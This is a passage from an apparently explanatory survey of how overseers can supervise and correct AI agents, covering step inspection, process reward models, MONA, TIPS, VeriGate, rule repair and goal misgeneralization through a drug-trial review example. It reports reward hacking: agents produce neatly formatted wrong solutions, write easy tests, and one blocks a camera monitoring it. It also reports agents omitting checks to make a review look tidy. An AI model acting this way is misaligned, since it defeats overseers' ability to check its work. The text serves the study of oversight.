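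Inspecting the work partway through shortens the distance between a step and the next observation. In a 100-step task with η = 0.7, detecting the earliest faults from the outcome alone would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ runs. Three evenly spaced inspections leave no step more than 25 steps from the next inspection or the outcome, and reduce the number of runs to about 75,000. Even spacing is best when every step weakens the evidence equally. Emadi shows that when steps differ, the overseer should put each inspection as late as the available runs allow, which places inspections closer together where the evidence weakens fastest.

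The two theories reach different conclusions because they assume different things:

| | Outcomes nearly suffice | Outcomes fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a run | The sum of its step rewards | Pass or fail, set by the final state |
| How well records cover new behaviour | Bounded, even for long runs | Exponentially worse as runs get longer |
| Evidence about an early fault | Recoverable by comparing many overlapping runs | Fades by at least a fixed proportion at every step |
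| Runs needed | Grow as a power of the length | Grow exponentially with distance from the end |

Outcomes can be uninformative even when a task is short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step task in which a learner that sees only outcomes needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features the reward depends on. With feedback on each step, the number of attempts grows only with the square of the number of features. The paper also includes a favourable result for learning from outcomes, which applies to tasks where a modest set of data can cover everything the agent might do.

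An agent that writes long plans is closer to the pessimistic case, since it rarely repeats a whole run. But an overseer can't yet use the pessimistic theory to work out how many inspections to make. Emadi confirmed the rate of decay on artificial chains with known values of η, but left estimating η and Δ² from data to future work. The evidence of some faults also doesn't fade. If omitting the drop-outs always led to a wrong verdict and including them always led to a right one, the outcome would show the fault however many steps came between. The theory also covers only evidence from outcomes, whereas a capable language model can often recognise a bad step by reading it.

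### Learning to check steps from outcomes

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) make use of that ability in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, TIPS, trains a language model to judge other models' solutions. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step right or wrong, and says whether the final answer is correct. It is rewarded only for judging the final answer correctly, not for its step marks. But a model that checks the steps carefully should judge the answer correctly more often, so training should also improve its checking.

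An earlier method, *AutoPSV* (2024), also starts from outcomes. It trains a model to estimate, after each step, the chance that the solution will end correctly. It then marks as the error the first step where this estimate falls by a large proportion, such as from 80% to 40%. Unlike TIPS, this model does not write out its reasons.

Fan and colleagues tested both on ProcessBench, a set of math solutions. For each one, the checker must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a checker that never reports an error scores zero.

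| Checker | Training as a step checker | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | 3,200 solutions with outcome labels | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Labels from restarts and from a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| AutoPSV, 4 billion parameters | 197,000 solutions with outcome labels | 45.3 |

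The TIPS model scored 60.3 before this training. The table shows that a checker can become good at finding mathematical errors without anyone marking a step. It doesn't fairly compare kinds of label, because the models differ in size and age, and the one trained on human labels is older. o1-mini scored highest, at 87.9, with no special training, and the comparison includes few of the strongest reasoning models, so that score is unlikely to be the limit.

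Fan and colleagues support the method with a result from information theory. The information that the model's reasoning carries about the step labels, measured in bits, is at least

difficulty − outcome error − looseness

Difficulty is how uncertain the outcome is before the model reasons. Outcome error is the uncertainty corresponding to how often the model misjudges the outcome. Looseness is how uncertain the outcome would remain even if someone knew every step label. Suppose the outcome starts as a coin toss (1 bit), the model misjudges it 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the looseness is 0.1 bits. The reasoning must then carry at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. That information might only be a good indication that *some* step is wrong. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model can locate the error, so the evidence that it can comes from the benchmark.

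In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at judging answers as it trained, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. The researchers think it learnt a shortcut for predicting failure. They recommend starting from models that already reason well step by step, and stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter.

Gains were also much smaller on tasks for agents that use tools. On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a checker can find the first bad step in an agent's run, TIPS raised the same model's average accuracy from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that agents often fail because they skip an action or gather too little evidence, and that such failures don't always involve a visibly wrong step. The drug trial is a failure of this kind, so the high scores on mathematics are weak evidence of whether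 a checker would notice that nobody had counted the drop-outs.

### Scores that an agent can exploit

A process reward model makes mistakes, and an agent trained on its scores can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained language models on mathematics, rewarding each solution with the product of its step scores. On a set of hard problems, the step scores rose quickly while the number of correct answers barely changed. One high-scoring solution was neatly numbered and explained every stage, but contained a basic error and reached the wrong answer.

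This hurt a model with 1.5 billion parameters the most. It solved 31% of school mathematics problems after training on step scores, compared with 71% after training on correct answers alone. A model with 7 billion parameters lost very little accuracy.

VeriGate uses step scores only when correctness offers nothing to learn from. The training method underneath it has a model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that do better than the group's average. If all the attempts fail, they are all equally bad and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts and a 5% chance of success on each, this happens about two thirds of the time. VeriGate handles the two situations differently:

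- If some attempts are correct and others aren't, it ignores the step scores and trains on correctness.
- If every attempt is wrong, it scores each step by adding up that step's score and the scores of all later steps, then compares the result with the average across the group.

Suppose the steps of a failed attempt score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Before the comparison, each step's score is added to the scores of the steps after it, giving 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2, so an early step earns credit for good work that follows it. Comparing within the group also removes one way to cheat. If a phrase raises every score by the same amount, it raises the average too, and the agent gains nothing by using it.

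The small model solved 72% of the school problems with VeriGate, and its score on one set of competition problems rose from 15% to 28%. The larger model improved only slightly, going from 6.7% to 10% on the hardest test, or one more problem out of 30. Agrawal and colleagues then used a second process reward model to check whether the agents were still exploiting the scorer. Solutions from agents trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training but 0.03 on the second. VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its training depended less on one scorer's quirks. But under 2% of the answers were correct with either method, so better step scores had not yet led to more solved problems on this hard set.

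The gate also depends on checking the final answer automatically. An overseer who has to judge by hand whether each drug trial deserves trust can't check thousands of attempts.

Reward models can also penalise good work. Agrawal and colleagues found that many correct solutions to harder problems received low scores. The reward model may have marked valid steps as wrong because they were unfamiliar, though the researchers did not test this. Part of the cause may be that step scores are multiplied together, so a correct solution with 60 steps scores only about 30% even if every step gets 98%. Low scores for unfamiliar steps are a particular concern when an agent has knowledge its overseer lacks. If the agent compares the dates when two hospitals recorded their results, and no statistician in the training data did so, a low score could train the agent to skip a useful check.

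The overseer can reduce this risk by marking doubtful steps "unsure" and investigating them before training on them. They should also be careful about which text they score, because penalising an agent's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

### Approving one step at a time

An agent can also exploit its scores through a plan that extends over several steps, each of which looks harmless. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a training method meant to remove the incentive for such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for the sake of all the rewards that follow it:

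rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ is slightly less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less. MONA trains it to maximise only

rᴵₜ + rᴬₜ

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still take steps whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can foresee them.

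Suppose the drug-trial agent first chooses its list of checks and then writes the review. The overseer scores the list 6 if it includes drop-outs and 5 if it doesn't. The finished review scores 5 if the list included drop-outs, because it is full of complications, and 9 if it didn't, because it looks tidy. If γ is close to 1, ordinary training judges the choice of list by the total, about 11 with drop-outs and 14 without, so it teaches the agent to omit them. MONA judges that choice only by the list's own score, so it teaches the agent to include drop-outs even if the overseer doesn't realise that the tidy review is misleading.

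This works only if the overseer bases approval on their own forecast. If they waited for the finished review before scoring the list, the 9 points would influence that score and bring the incentive back.

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, tested it on two short language-model tasks and a simple grid world with more steps. In one language task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learnt to write tests that were easy to pass. In the grid world, the agent learnt to block a camera that was monitoring its work. MONA prevented both without giving the overseer extra information or requiring it to detect either trick. Agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward but behaved more as the designers intended.

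MONA also makes the agent give up good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. Training a chess program this way would not reward a sacrifice whose benefit comes 20 moves later unless the overseer already saw the point of it. Christiano raised a similar objection to rejecting everything that people don't understand. The loss is small when the overseer can judge well where a step leads, but it could be large when the agent's main advantage is planning further ahead than the overseer can.

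MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits. *MONA* presents this as a trade-off, since an exploit confined to one step should be easier to deal with than one spread over many. But the overseer still has to recognise the exploit. An overseer who prefers shorter lists because they are quicker to read will train the agent to omit the drop-outs.

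## Correcting the reasons themselves

If an overseer gives "Give the verdict now" a low score, the agent learns that it stopped too early, but not what it should have done first. It might learn to count the drop-outs, or just to add any fifth check. The overseer could remove this ambiguity by correcting the reason as well as the choice, for instance by telling the agent that the manufacturer's summary is not a reason to trust a trial. This works only if the overseer can find the agent's reason and changing that reason changes what the agent does. Both conditions held for the expert systems of the 1970s, which followed rules that people had written.

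### Repairing a written rule

MYCIN was an expert system that interviewed a doctor about a patient and recommended antibiotics. Its rules had the form "if these conditions hold, there is evidence for this conclusion". *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that let medical experts find and repair faults in those rules without knowing how to program.

In his main example, MYCIN attributes an infection to two bacteria, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria are missing. The repair then goes like this:

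1. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that led to *Pseudomonas*. One of its conditions is that the bacterium's category is unknown.
2. The expert says that the rule is correct but shouldn't have applied, because MYCIN should have worked out the category.
3. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that could have supplied the right category, and marks the conditions that failed. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient.
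4. A rule must therefore be missing. TEIRESIAS asks for one that would give the right category for this patient, and the expert types it in.
5. TEIRESIAS compares the new rule with similar ones, most of which also mention where the bacterium entered the body. It offers to add that condition, and the expert agrees.
6. MYCIN runs the case again and names the bacteria the expert wanted.

The one new rule fixed all three errors, because an existing rule could now use the category to identify the two missing bacteria. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so the example shows how the procedure works but not how often it succeeds. He thought adding one rule at a time suited nearly finished systems, where a fault may come from only one or two missing rules.

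The missing rule was an omission, which is the hardest kind of fault to see in the drug trial's four checks. TEIRESIAS could expose it because every conclusion in MYCIN comes from a rule. When the right conclusion is absent, TEIRESIAS can list every rule that might have produced it and show why each one failed, whereas the overseer of an opaque agent has no such list to search.

The procedure also helps experts state tacit knowledge. Davis compares two ways of questioning an expert. One is to ask what a program should know about a patient. The other is to show the expert a particular mistake, with all the facts and rules behind it, and ask what they know that would have avoided it. The second question is much easier to answer, even if nobody has put that knowledge into words before. A statistician might struggle to list everything a trial review should cover, but find the missing question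 when shown one bad verdict and the steps that led to it.

Davis assumed that the expert could understand how the program reasoned and could state the missing knowledge in the same terms. He expected this to hold for medical or financial advice but not for recognising speech or scenes, where much of the work is low-level signal processing. Even when the rules were readable, he saw no easy way to tell from them what was missing. The suggestion in step 5 also depends on the existing rules being right, so if they all left out the same condition, TEIRESIAS would not propose it.

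### Learning a rule from a proof

An expert using TEIRESIAS has to write the new rule. *LEAP* (Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg, 1985) described a "learning apprentice" for designing computer chips that could learn rules by watching an expert work. When an engineer designed part of a circuit by hand, LEAP tried to prove that the design did what it was supposed to do. It then turned the design into a general rule, keeping only the conditions the proof had used. Researchers call this explanation-based learning.

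Suppose an engineer needs a circuit that outputs 1 when at least one of A and B is 1 and at least one of C and D is 1. The engineer builds it from three NOR gates, each of which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0:

output = NOR(NOR(A, B), NOR(C, D))

The last gate outputs 1 only if both inner gates output 0, which happens when each inner gate has at least one input of 1. This proves the design is correct. The proof doesn't depend on what signals A, B, C and D carry or what the chip is for, so the learner can drop those details and use the design wherever it needs this function. A learner that only copied examples would need to see many different chips to find out that those details don't matter.

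An agent that copies a statistician's question about drop-outs might learn to ask it only when the manufacturer paid for the trial. Explanation-based learning could also prevent this mistake. The agent would already have to know that random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, that patients leaving can make them less comparable, and that comparing unlike groups can mislead. From these facts it could prove that the question is worth asking. The proof doesn't involve funding, so the rule wouldn't depend on it, and one demonstration would be enough.

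Those three statements are a small *domain theory*, a set of facts and rules from which the learner can derive why a step works. Circuit design has an exact domain theory, but most tasks people want agents to do lack one. If the theory lacks the statement about patients leaving, the learner cannot prove that the statistician's question is useful or generalize from it. Explanation-based learning makes the consequences of existing knowledge easier to use, but someone has to supply that knowledge first.

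An opaque agent may have learned something equivalent in training, but as numerical weights that nobody can use as premises in a proof. If asked, a language model can write out the three statements and even a valid argument from them. As with its account of adding 36 and 59, writing the argument doesn't show that the model used it.

### Correcting an explanation by adding examples

Later methods work with models that have no written rules. They estimate what influenced a prediction and let a person object to that influence. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017; not the Ross who developed DAgger) shows why this matters with the example of a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients. The model learnt that asthma lowered the risk of returning to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had done better because they had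 received better care. An overseer who compared the model's predictions with the records would have seen nothing wrong, because the records contained the same pattern.

In explanatory interactive learning, the learner shows a person its prediction and an explanation, and the person can correct either. Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, introduced in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), works as follows:

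1. The learner picks an example that should be informative and predicts its label.
2. A separate program estimates which parts of the example influenced the prediction. It can do this by removing parts, seeing how the prediction changes, and fitting a simple formula to the results.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that part.
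4. For each marked part, the program makes several copies of the example in which only that part is different. The copies keep the original label.
5. The learner trains on the copies along with everything else, and the process repeats.

Suppose an agent rightly distrusts a drug trial, but the explanation highlights the manufacturer's name. The overseer marks the name as irrelevant, and the program makes five copies of the report with different names, all labelled "don't trust". If the agent relied on the name, it will get some of the copies wrong, and training will push it toward something that all six reports have in common. That could be the trial's drop-outs, which are a valid reason for distrust, or another false cue that the overseer hasn't marked.

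Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tested this on pictures of clothing. Each picture had a small patch in one corner whose shade indicated the correct label during training but was random in the test. The uncorrected network scored 97% on the training pictures and 48% on the test. Adding one altered copy of each picture raised the test score to 82%. Three copies raised it to 85%, and five brought no further gain. A program took the person's place and marked every misleading patch correctly, so these results depend on perfect feedback.

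### Penalizing a wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez instead build the correction into the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term rewards right answers, since it is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. For the nth example, yₙₖ is 1 if the correct label is k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to label k.

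The second term penalizes wrong reasons. The overseer marks feature j by setting Aₙⱼ to 1 if the feature should not matter for example n. Otherwise Aₙⱼ is 0 and the feature adds nothing to the sum. The expression after Aₙⱼ is a slope that measures how much the model's log probabilities, added over all the labels, change when feature j changes slightly. The slope is squared, so a marked feature with a slope of 2 adds 4 to the sum, while one with a slope of 0.5 adds only 0.25.

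The third term keeps the model's weights, θᵢ, from growing too large, a common precaution unrelated to explanations. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. Designers usually choose such settings by testing accuracy on examples held back from training. Here that could favour a model that uses the false cue, because the held-back examples also contain it. Ross and colleagues recommend setting λ₁ so that the first two terms are roughly the same size.

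The loss penalizes the use of features that people have marked as irrelevant, but does not ban it, since those people may be wrong. It does not specify which features the model should use, because a relevant feature can rightly have a small slope when the model is already confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the slope should be.

In one test, the researchers put a grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. During training, the square's shade depended on the digit. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but only 55% when the shades were random. The same kind of network scored 96% on pictures without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network also scored 96% on the pictures with random shades.

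A simpler experiment shows how few marks may be enough. Either of two rules could sort its small coloured images into two classes: in one class, the four corners matched and three pixels in the top row all differed, and in the other class neither was true. The network always learnt the rule about the corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the total, made it learn the other rule. Only 50 marked images were needed if every training batch included some of them.

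An overseer with tacit knowledge may not know what to mark. Ross and colleagues suggest training a model, then training a second with a penalty for relying on whatever the first relied on most, and continuing until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then picks the model with the best reasons. On the digits, the second model ignored the squares and performed as well as a network trained without them, although nobody had marked anything. Some later models used the squares again, so the expert still has to choose. But a statistician who cannot say what a good review relies on may be able to recognise a good one.

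### The sugar beet leaves

Schramowski and colleagues used a version of this loss on a real scientific problem, detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet. They cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and took 2,410 images. Each image recorded many wavelengths, including some invisible to people. About half of the infected discs had no visible spots.

A neural network distinguished infected leaf discs from healthy ones with 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. That seemed too good for such a hard task, so the researchers made heat maps of the areas that affected its predictions. For infected discs, the network relied mainly on the agar around the leaf, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar reflected light differently under infected discs, so the network could use it to identify them.

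A plant biologist looked at the heat maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason. The researchers therefore marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant in every image and retrained the network. They did not have the biologist correct images one at a time, so the study tested her judgement but not a continuing exchange between her and the network.

After the correction, the heat maps covered only leaf tissue and often picked out the disease spots. The researchers had no images free of the false cue, so they tested both networks on images in which they had replaced the background with a uniform value:

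| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

A coin toss would achieve 50% accuracy. The corrected network looks slightly worse on the original images, so someone who judged the correction by that score alone would have rejected it.

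The correction failed on a second network, which received only ordinary color images. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made it ignore the background completely. The network they did correct relied mostly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the second network didn't have. Similarly, if an agent reviewing a drug trial cannot see the patient numbers, telling it to ignore the manufacturer's summary will leave it with little evidence, so the overseer would have to give it the numbers first.

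### Overwriting a concept

A *concept bottleneck model* produces its answer from intermediate concepts that people have named, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs. One part of the model, g, estimates the concepts from the input x, and a second part, f, works out the answer from those estimates alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

In a model for drug trials, the concepts might be "patients were randomly assigned" and "similar numbers dropped out of each group". Suppose the model estimates them at 0.97 and 0.8, and f returns "trust" because both are above 0.5. An overseer who has seen the drop-out figures changes 0.8 to 0, and the verdict becomes "don't trust". The overseer doesn't need to know how g arrived at 0.8. The change affects only this trial, so someone has to train g on the corrected value to stop the mistake from recurring.

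Koh and colleagues introduced the name "concept bottleneck models" in 2020, with models that graded arthritis in knee X-rays and identified bird species. These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and became more accurate when the researchers corrected mistaken concept values.

A concept bottleneck is effectively a fixed task breakdown in which g answers the subquestions and f combines the answers. It can therefore have the same faults, including a missing concept. Leakage, where a concept's value carries information that its label doesn't cover, can hide a missing concept.

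Suppose the concepts don't include drop-outs. If both parts of the model train together on verdicts, g can still pass on what it detects about drop-outs by slightly changing another value. It might give "chance assigned the patients" a value of 0.98 when few patients left and 0.90 when many did. A reader would take both values as yes, but f can learn to give the verdict "trust" only when the value is above 0.95. The model then gives the right verdict on the drug trial, even though its list of concepts appears to lack the information needed to reach it. If an overseer confirms that chance did assign the patients and changes 0.90 to 1, this true correction changes the verdict to "trust", which is wrong.

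Designers can prevent this particular trick by training f only on concept values that people set to exactly 0 or 1, so it never learns to use small differences. The model will then get the drug trial wrong until somebody adds the missing concept. Its score will be lower, but the overseer can find the reason in the list.

### When the explanation changes but the behaviour does not

Even without leakage, the loss of Ross and colleagues can fail to do what the overseer intended, because it measures only how the model responds to small changes. Suppose the manufacturer's summary is either cautious (0) or enthusiastic (1), and the model's output is flat near 0 and 1 but rises steeply in between. The slope is zero for every report in the training data, so there is no penalty, even though replacing a cautious summary with an enthusiastic one still reverses the verdict.

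CAIPI is a better safeguard here because it makes the full replacement in its altered copies and trains the model on them. It also doesn't need slopes, so it works with models whose internals the overseer can't see. But an agent can satisfy either method by switching to another cue that tends to occur with the forbidden one. If enthusiastic summaries usually come with glossy charts, the agent may start relying on the charts.

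A clean explanation after training is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked. In the sugar beet study, the tests with a replaced background are more convincing than the new heat maps, because those tests measured what the network did without the cue.

People may nevertheless judge a model largely by its explanations. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated AI learning to sort simple images, as its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. One group saw explanations that settled on the right rule, another saw ones that settled on a wrong rule, and a third saw none. All three groups saw the same predictions, but people who saw the wrong rule trusted the AI less than the other two groups did. This is sensible if the explanations are faithful, but if they aren't, an overseer may come to trust an agent because its explanation has improved, even though its behaviour hasn't.

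### False cues that nobody suspects

All these corrections begin with a person noticing a bad reason. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people notice bad reasons they aren't expecting. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a false cue to one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class.

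The researchers tried three kinds of explanation. The first highlights the parts of an image that affected the prediction, the second measures reliance on concepts the user names, and the third lists the most influential training examples. When the user knew what to look for, the first two could detect the tag and the stripes but were worse at detecting the blur. When the user didn't know about the cue and looked only at images without it, none reliably distinguished a faulty network from a sound one. Highlighting could also suggest that a sound network was using a cue it ignored.

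In a further study, 200 people used explanations to decide whether to recommend a dog-breed model. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible false cues. Explanations based on named concepts helped people detect the problem, but only when they had been warned and the cues were visible. No other type of explanation helped either group.

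Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain evidence that a network relies on a false cue, even if people can't see it. For each of three false cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. On one set of simple images, the classifier was right 71–89% of the time for networks it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

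The two results are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues mainly measured what a person could learn from explanations, while Cardozo and colleagues measured what a trained classifier could. The classifier had learnt from many networks that its designers knew to be faulty in one particular way. An overseer has one agent and doesn't know what is wrong with it, so they couldn't easily train such a classifier.

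### Agents that give their reasons in words

The experiments with modern networks in this area used classifiers, mostly of images. A biologist could mark the background of a leaf image as irrelevant because it is separate from the leaf. Schramowski and colleagues found right and wrong reasons harder to define for language. In a drug-trial report, the sentence that praises the drug may also give the number of patients, so an overseer can't simply mark it as irrelevant.

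Correcting a task breakdown is also difficult because these methods are better at removing reasons than at adding missing ones. In CAIPI, the person can mark only parts that the explanation has highlighted, so if the agent ignored the drop-outs, there is nothing to mark. The overseer can object to the manufacturer's summary, but the agent may then rely on another part of the report that also leaves out the drop-outs. Schramowski and colleagues discuss a related method, HINT, which trains a network to attend to areas a person has chosen, but the person must know the right reason.

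An overseer can also use this kind of altered copy to teach the agent a reason it lacks, by changing a relevant part and the label with it. For the drug trial, the overseer could train the agent on two reports that differ only in how many patients dropped out, one labeled "trust" and the other "don't trust". To correct the task breakdown as well, the overseer can add the question about drop-outs to the example plan for both reports, since the agent can't know which kind of report it has until it asks.

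Editing the agent's written reason is easier but less dependable. The overseer might replace "the summary describes the trial as sound" with "the report doesn't say who left". As with PISTA's written explanations, changing the text won't change the agent's choices if they don't depend on it.

Even if a stated reason may be false, the overseer can treat it as a suggestion about which examples to make. If the agent says it trusted the summary, the overseer can write several versions of the report with different summaries and train the agent to give the same verdict on all of them. If the summary was the cause, this training corrects the agent's reliance on it. If it wasn't, the agent will already give the same verdict on every version, and the overseer will have wasted only some effort.

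## Whether a correction holds in new situations

A correction can fix only the case that prompted it, generalize as the overseer intended, or spread to cases where it doesn't belong. For example, training on altered copies of one trial report may teach an agent to ask about drop-outs in that report and similar ones, but the agent may not ask about them when the next trial has a different design.

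Suppose the overseer has taught the agent to ask how many patients left each group, and why. The agent then reviews a crossover trial, in which 200 patients each take the drug for a month and the placebo for a month, in random order. Sixty patients leave before finishing both months, and the report gives results only for the other 140. The agent asks its question, finds 140 results for the drug and 140 for the placebo, and sees nothing wrong. But an appendix shows that 55 of the 60 left while taking the drug. The agent should have asked what patients were taking when they left.

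Another trial gives a single dose to patients who are already under anaesthetic and measures their blood pressure five minutes later, so none of them could have left before the measurement. If the agent distrusts this trial because the report gives no drop-out figures, it is applying the correction too broadly.

| Result of the correction | Original trial | Crossover trial | Trial under anaesthetic |
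|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes only the corrected case | Finds the drop-outs | Misses the problem | Doesn't ask |
| Generalizes as intended | Finds the drop-outs | Asks what people were taking when they left | Sees that the question doesn't apply |
| Spreads too far | Finds the drop-outs | May or may not find the problem | Distrusts a sound trial |

A correction can also be applied too narrowly and too broadly at once. An agent that had learnt only the wording of the question would miss the problem in the crossover trial and still complain about the trial under anaesthetic. The overseer therefore can't fix this just by making the correction broader or narrower.

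### Copying the right choice for the wrong reason

An agent that learns from demonstrations may respond to something that only accompanies the expert's reason for acting. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings, one of them with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the network that can see it learns to brake when the light is on. This network predicts the recorded driver's braking very well, but on the road the light comes on only once the car is already braking, so it drives badly, and worse than the network with less information.

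De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in a simple car-control problem, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. They showed the agent its previous action, which in the games meant drawing a small number on the screen. Experts often repeat an action for several moments, so the previous action predicts the next one well. Agents with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as agents without it, or never did as well. In Pong, the agent that could see its previous action was better at predicting expert moves it hadn't trained on, but it scored fewer points.

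If an overseer tests a correction on spare examples from the same expert, an agent that relies on a false cue can pass, because the spare examples contain the same cue. In an earlier driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, a network given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than a network without them. But when it drove, it covered only about half the distance the other network did and needed more than twice as many interventions.

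Their remedy is to look for situations that separate the possible reasons:

1. Train one network to act with any combination of its inputs hidden. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each represents a hypothesis about which inputs matter.
2. Run the network and find the situations in which these versions of it disagree most.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations.
4. Keep the version that best fits the expert's answers.

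If the drug-trial agent might be responding to any combination of three cues, there are eight versions to compare. The statistician would label only the reports on which the versions differ, such as one on a publicly funded trial with unequal drop-outs, and wouldn't have to say which cue mattered.

On the two simpler tasks, asking the expert worked with far fewer labels than DAgger, which labels every situation the agent reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of labels to get similar results on the car problem and tens of thousands on the hopping robot. But asking the expert didn't work on the Atari games, so the researchers had to let the different versions play and see which scored best. An overseer can do that only if the task provides a score. The method also needs inputs that separate cleanly into factors, and a written report doesn't separate that way.

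Other kinds of correction have the same weakness. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which people compared or ranked the robot's behaviour and a model learnt a reward function from their choices. The model relied on the wrong features even with many comparisons. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to reduce causal confusion in agents that copy them. This could suit an overseer with tacit knowledge, since a statistician may look at the patient numbers before being able to say why. It would help less when the important number isn't in the report.

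### Pursuing the wrong goal well

An agent that learns from rewards can go wrong in a similar way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

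Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, requires a stand-in that accompanies the real goal in training but not later. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer a stand-in when it is easier to detect than the real goal or comes up more often. In one maze, an agent that had learnt to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward in training had been correct, but the agent couldn't learn from it whether colour or shape mattered.

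In another of their experiments, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though it needed only half of them. It had come to treat the subtask of collecting keys as a goal in itself. A drug-trial agent could do the same if its training rewarded counting drop-outs in trials where the count always mattered. It might then spend its time searching for drop-outs in the trial under anaesthetic.

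More varied training helps if it varies the relevant feature. CoinRun's levels already differed in many ways, but the agent still learned to run to the right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved its behaviour. In a maze where the goal had always been in one corner, the researchers let its position vary within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A few crossover trials may therefore help the overseer more than many additional reports on ordinary trials.

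Random variation won't always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds still learnt the wrong goal. Suppose a solved level is worth 10 points and the wrong goal leads to different behaviour from the real one on only 2% of levels. An agent with the wrong goal could score nothing on those levels and lose only 0.2 points per level on average. Its *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and its own, would be 10 points on each of those levels. Methods that chose training levels by regret were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the maximum regret. An overseer can similarly look for the reports on which a corrected agent does worst, instead of taking a random sample.

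### A recent test on language models

Those agents were small networks playing games. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model whose training could succeed on one set of questions and ruin its performance on another. They first taught it to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions marked "A" correctly and refuses those marked "B", and Bob does the opposite. The questions themselves are identical. After this stage, the model behaves approximately like a mixture,

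π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x)

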